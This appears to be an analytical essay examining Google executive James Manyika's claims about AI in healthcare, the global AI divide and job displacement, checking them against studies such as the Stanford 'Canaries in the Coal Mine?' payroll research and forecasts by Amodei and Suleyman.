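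His main example is tuberculosis. He told Chatham House that 30 to 40% of people with the disease go undiagnosed because their communities lack the means to test them. That was true earlier in the decade, but World Health Organization figures for 2023 suggest the share had fallen to about a quarter. Where there is no radiologist, an AI system can check chest X-rays for signs of the disease and identify who needs a laboratory test. According to Google's *Creating Digital Pathways for All* (2025), Manyika said at a World Bank event in March 2025 that a year-long study in Zambia and India had found such tools as accurate as expert doctors.

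Published evidence broadly supports him. In a 2023 paper in *Radiology*, Sahar Kazemzadeh and colleagues at Google tested a system on X-rays from four countries, including Zambia and India. It caught 88% of tuberculosis cases, compared with 75% for a group of Indian radiologists, and correctly cleared 79% of people without the disease, compared with 84%. At those rates, if a clinic screened 1,000 people, 20 of whom had tuberculosis, the AI would find about three more cases than the radiologists and send about 50 more healthy people for a test they didn't need. That is a good trade if the clinic can afford the tests, and a much better one if nobody would otherwise read the X-rays.

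When people tell Manyika that AI isn't good enough, he asks, "compared to what?" He told Platformer that an AI system might be worse than Stanford's hospital, near his home in San Francisco, and still be far better than the care available elsewhere. He also had poor parts of America in mind. It had struck him that some US counties have ten times as many cancer specialists as others.

When Newton suggested that the same question applied to driverless cars, Manyika said that the "incidence rate" for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was 30 times better than for a typical human driver. He didn't say which incidents he meant, and Waymo's main published figures are lower. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries,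 which is between six and seven times better. Later company figures, covering more than 100 million miles, show around 90% fewer, or ten times better. The closest match to his claim is 96% fewer injuries from collisions at junctions, which is 25 times better; 30 times better would require about 97% fewer. Waymo's record is impressive without the exaggeration, although deaths are too rare for a firm comparison.

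A critic could object that "compared to what?" can be used to excuse weak products for poor communities. If the alternative is always no doctor at all, almost any product will seem acceptable, and poor patients will get software while rich patients see specialists. This comparison also treats the shortage of doctors as fixed. A health ministry deciding whether to buy an AI system should compare it with other uses of the money, such as training nurses.

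The best reply is that Google compared the tuberculosis system with radiologists, rather than giving it an easier test because its patients were poor, and it performed about as well as they did. If clinics had to wait for a perfect system, sick people would go undiagnosed for years while governments trained more doctors. This reply works only for products that have passed a comparable test among the people who will use them. It does not justify using a general chatbot for medical advice in a language in which nobody has checked its answers.

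### The AI divide

In Davos in January 2026, Manyika warned that the digital divide could turn into an AI divide, with some countries and people gaining from the technology while others go without. Business Today's *Google’s James Manyika warns about digital divide turning into AI divide* (2026) quotes him as saying that preventing this would take infrastructure, connectivity, and people with the skills to use the tools. Speakers at a UN event had already used the phrase in September 2024, according to Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024). Manyika told Semafor in September 2026 that the Global South was "a little bit more optimistic" about AI than the West, as Capelouto reported.

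Manyika has passed on two complaints from those countries. The first is that they have little part in developing AI, so the models don't reflect their languages, data or interests. The second is that they have little say in how the world governs it. The advisory body's final report supports both. It found that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training big AI models was in a developing country, and that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven recent international AI governance initiatives it examined.

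His remedies mostly address the first complaint. Google offers Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download and adapt, and has made AlphaFold's predictions free. Google Translate covered about 250 languages when he spoke at the World Bank in 2025, and 300 by autumn 2026. Google also reported training more than 100 million people in digital skills and promised another $120 million for training. It has AI research centres in Ghana and Kenya, and Manyika said that researchers based in Africa ran the tuberculosis pilot in Zambia.

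African researchers at the research centres can choose problems that matter locally, and a developer with a copy of Gemma, one of Google's open models, can adapt it to a new language without waiting for Google. But Google still decides which models to release, which languages to add and how much to spend in Accra or Nairobi. At Chatham House, a Zimbabwean viewer, Robert Sulemani, complained that programmes for trying out new AI tools were almost entirely limited to people in the United States and Britain. Manyika answered that "Africa is being included" and described the research centres, but didn't say whether Google would open those programmes to Africans.

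He ended that event with the example of COVID vaccines, which the world developed quickly but did not share well. Many African governments also concluded from the pandemic that they needed their own factories as well as donated doses. The equivalent in AI would be computing power that poorer countries control, and the advisory body proposed a global fund to help pay for it. None of Manyika's own remedies gives those countries a vote on what Google does. The UN's scientific panel and dialogue do let them take part, but the companies that build the most powerful models don't have to follow the resulting advice.

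## His bet against rapid job loss

Manyika expects AI to change far more jobs than it destroys, at least over the next decade. When Casey Newton told him in May 2026 that leaders at Microsoft and Anthropic foresaw something much worse, Manyika answered, "let's take the bet." His reasons have hardly changed since his McKinsey days. He told Platformer that some jobs will decline, some will grow and many more will change, and that the debate is only about the mix.

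### Tasks and occupations

An occupation is made up of many tasks, so an accountant whose software checks the invoices still has plenty to do. Manyika said that AI can now automate many more tasks than it could a decade ago. But he estimated that under 10% of the 850 to 1,000 occupations that US government statisticians track have about 90% of their tasks automatable. He said most labour economists disagree only about whether that share will be closer to 2 or 3%, or to 9 or 10%, in the next decade.

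Newton had cited McKinsey's older figures as about 50% of tasks and 10% of occupations, and concluded that the share of occupations had barely moved. But *A Future That Works*, which Manyika and his McKinsey colleagues published in January 2017, estimated that existing technology could automate about half of the activities people are paid to do and fully automate fewer than 5% of occupations, not 10%. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* repeated this that December. Manyika did not correct Newton. His own new figure uses a lower threshold, 90% of tasks instead of all of them, so comparing it with the old one can't show whether the share has risen. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* was also less reassuring than his summary of it, since it estimated that between 75 million and 375 million people worldwide might have to change occupation by 2030.

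He gave two reasons why whole jobs are hard to automate: AI can't yet do some of the tasks, and many tasks depend on one another. The first reason is weakening quickly. Manyika said that a system could work predictably for perhaps a minute in 2017, and for "up to four-plus hours" on some tasks by May 2026. By the end of that year, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his argument now relies mainly on the second reason.

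### Weak links and demand

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI makes nine of them ten times faster. Those nine hours shrink to 0.9. The tenth hour, perhaps a meeting with the client, takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 1.9 hours and is only about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did the nine hours' work instantly, the job would still take an hour. Manyika calls the slow part the weak link. Under the rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

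This explains why an employer still needs a person, but not how many people. A firm with the same number of orders now needs only 19% of the hours. If the work becomes cheaper and customers want twice as much of it, the firm needs 3.8 hours for every ten it used to need, so 62% of the hours are still gone. If they want ten times as much, it needs 19 hours for every ten and has to hire. In this example, demand must grow to 5.3 times its original level to keep employment the same.

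Manyika thinks demand for software can grow that much. "We haven't built all the software we're going to build," he told Newton, adding that demand for developers was rising. At Google, he said, developers now spend less time fixing bugs and more time managing AI agents. He accepted that demand for some other things is limited and that jobs in those fields could disappear, but he didn't say which fields.

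At Chatham House, the broadcaster Robert Peston pressed Manyika with a hypothetical government that closed the hole in the National Health Service's budget by sacking every family doctor and replacing them with apps. Manyika answered that the world has too few doctors, and that if AI helps them, people will get more care. He suggested that the time to worry about having too many would be when NHS waiting lists are at zero. He added that doctors with AI do better than doctors without it.

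But patients' need for care creates jobs only if somebody pays for it. In Britain the government sets the health budget, and Peston's imaginary government wanted to spend less. The evidence on doctors assisted by AI was also more mixed than Manyika suggested. That October, Ethan Goh and colleagues had published a trial in *JAMA Network Open* in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases leave out much of what a doctor does, but the result makes Peston's question harder to dismiss.

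Manyika's historical examples are also compatible with job losses. He pointed out that bank tellers still exist, although their work has changed since 1970. But Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that US teller employment fell sharply over two decades. Manyika also cited the economist David Autor's finding that over 60% of today's jobs didn't exist in 1945. Autor and colleagues started from 1940 and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that were new since then. Those jobs took almost 80 years to appear, so the finding offers little reassurance to somebody who loses a job this year.

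### What Amodei and Suleyman predicted

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made his best-known forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on May 28. He said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. He described one possible future in which cancer is curable, the economy grows 10% a year and the government balances its budget, but a fifth of the population has no work. He expected companies to move from using AI to help staff to replacing them with it, perhaps within two years. Fortune (2026) reported that in Davos in January 2026 he repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs.

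Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a shorter deadline in an interview that the *Financial Times* published on February 11, 2026. Speaking of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers, he said "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. ARY News turned this into a forecast about work as a whole in its headline, *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026), and Newton put it to Manyika in much the same way. But Suleyman was talking about tasks, so he and Manyika could both be right if most of a lawyer's tasks become automatable and the rest do not.

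Manyika said that some predictions that half of all jobs would be gone in two years "were made two years ago", and that "two years is up." Neither Amodei's forecast nor Suleyman's fits that description. Amodei's was one year old, covered only entry-level white-collar jobs and had a deadline of May 2030. Suleyman's was three months old. The closest match is probably an old prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that AI would displace half of all jobs by 2027. Lee stood by it in May 2024, and its deadline had not passed either.

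Manyika and Amodei disagree less than the talk of a bet suggests. At a briefing in New York on May 5, 2026, two weeks before the Platformer interview, Amodei used both of Manyika's arguments. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people will do the remaining 10%, and that part will expand to fill their time. He also cited the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who saw that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. But he warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could strain the economy in unusual ways. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Manyika expects AI to spread faster than the Industrial Revolution did, but more slowly than the people who build it assume. He said that San Francisco has had driverless cars for three years, but people in Chicago have no idea what he is talking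 about when he mentions them.

### "Canaries in the Coal Mine"

The best-known evidence of harm so far concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, and compared workers of different ages.

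From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

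The same records support Manyika's view of the economy as a whole. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it grew by about 4%.

Manyika told Newton that the sharp declines began around October 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and businesses adopted such tools later still, so he blamed interest rates and the after-effects of COVID, and attributed "a tiny sliver" at most to AI. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* at the time (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) put the relative decline at 16%, using a method that adjusts for changes affecting a whole firm.

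He is right that the decline began before ChatGPT. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic and had been losing ground since mid-2020. But by November 2022 they were roughly back to where they had been in 2018 and 2019, relative to young people in the least exposed jobs. If the decline were only an after-effect of COVID, it should have ended at about that point. Instead, they kept falling behind for more than three years. They fell 30 points from the peak in total, which left them 17 points below their pre-pandemic position.

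The researchers had also answered the point about timing in February 2026, three months before Manyika raised it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared workers within the same firm to remove the effect of anything that hit the whole company. On this test, the decline became notable only in 2024. They accepted that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall, which supports Manyika's account of 2022 and 2023 but not of the years after that, when many more firms were using AI. The test has since become less conclusive, because in the August 2026 revision its precision depends on which firms the researchers include.

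Interest rates are a weak explanation. Occupations exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to them than jobs such as construction, and adjusting for this leaves the gap between the most and least exposed young workers at about 18 points. Education is a more serious challenge to the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points. Something else may have hurt young graduates, or AI may hurt them because it is good at what universities teach. A national survey also shows a much smaller gap between 2022 and 2024, about 2 points compared with 13 in the payroll data. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The evidence supports neither the claim of "a tiny sliver" nor blaming AI for the whole 19%.

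Newton also asked what a new graduate should do. Manyika said the future was exciting and that computer science students need a broad education, because machines can now write lines of code. That may be good advice for an individual student, but if firms are hiring fewer beginners, better-prepared students will mostly be competing with each other for the same jobs.

### The wider labour market in 2026

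Manyika's view has support from inside Anthropic. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Unemployment was 4.2% in June and had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among others. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. But he found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, as the Stanford economists had.

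McCrory also pointed to US government projections of slower growth until 2034 in occupations such as technical writing, data entry and customer support. Demand for customer support may have a limit, since cheaper answers don't give people many more reasons to complain. But slower growth is much milder than Amodei's forecast for entry-level work.

### What would settle the bet

Manyika offered to bet against anybody who predicts that half of all jobs will disappear within two years. Almost nobody predicts this, and he could win even if Amodei turned out to be right. If US unemployment rose from 4.2% to 20%, about one worker in six would have lost their job, which would be a catastrophe but still well short of half.

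At the end of the interview, Newton proposed a harder test, that AI would not automate away 10% of jobs in the next year. He said Manyika had already told him this, although Manyika's 10% had referred to occupations that AI could almost fully automate, with no one-year deadline. Manyika accepted anyway: "I don't think we will. I'm happy to take bets." Neither man named a country or said how to tell whether AI was the cause, or whether new jobs would offset the lost ones. That last omission matters because American employers lay off around 20 million people in an ordinary year, equivalent to more than a tenth of all jobs.

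A fair version of the bet would compare the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have jobs in May 2026 with the share in May 2027. Unlike the unemployment rate, this measure includes people who have stopped looking for work. If the share hardly falls, Manyika wins, and the cause doesn't need to be settled. If it drops by a tenth, economists would still have to rule out an ordinary recession as the cause.

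But that measure would miss most of the young people in the Stanford study, who are central to Amodei's forecast. A better test of his claim is the number of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. That number had fallen by about 11% by June 2026, and would have to fall by about half by May 2030 for him to be right. The Stanford researchers now update their main figures every month, so readers can follow the trend before then.

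### Support for workers who have to move

Manyika told Newton that he loses sleep over how to support workers while they change jobs, not over job loss. He compared AI with the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports after China joined the world trading system. He put the total at about 4 million jobs, a small number in the US economy, but said that for people in the affected places and occupations "it was everything." His figure is at the high end. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated 2 to 2.4 million jobs lost between 1999 and 2011, while the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, put it at 3.7 million by 2018. The comparison doesn't depend on the exact number, since later work by Autor and colleagues found that the hardest-hit towns had still not recovered almost two decades later.

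The history of trade is also a reason not to take too much comfort from his argument. Economists who expected trade to make the country richer overall were largely right, but those gains did little for a furniture worker in North Carolina. National employment figures could likewise look healthy while AI does serious damage to a few occupations.

Manyika wants more training, wider AI literacy, investment in schools and communities, stronger safety nets and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when somebody loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. The United States has tried some of this through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said at the New York briefing that the programme had failed because the benefits were too hard to get. Its wage insurance worked better.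 Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that workers who qualified for it went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run.

But wage insurance would do nothing for graduates who haven't found a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure. If the Stanford researchers are right that firms are adjusting mainly by hiring fewer beginners, those graduates need something else, such as paid apprenticeships or subsidies for first jobs, and Manyika proposed neither.

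He also did not say who should pay. Amodei, who supports wage insurance too, has suggested that each time a model is used, the AI company give perhaps 3% of the revenue to the government to redistribute. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," he told Axios. Manyika asked companies, employers and governments to keep workers' transitions in mind, but made no comparable offer on Google's behalf.
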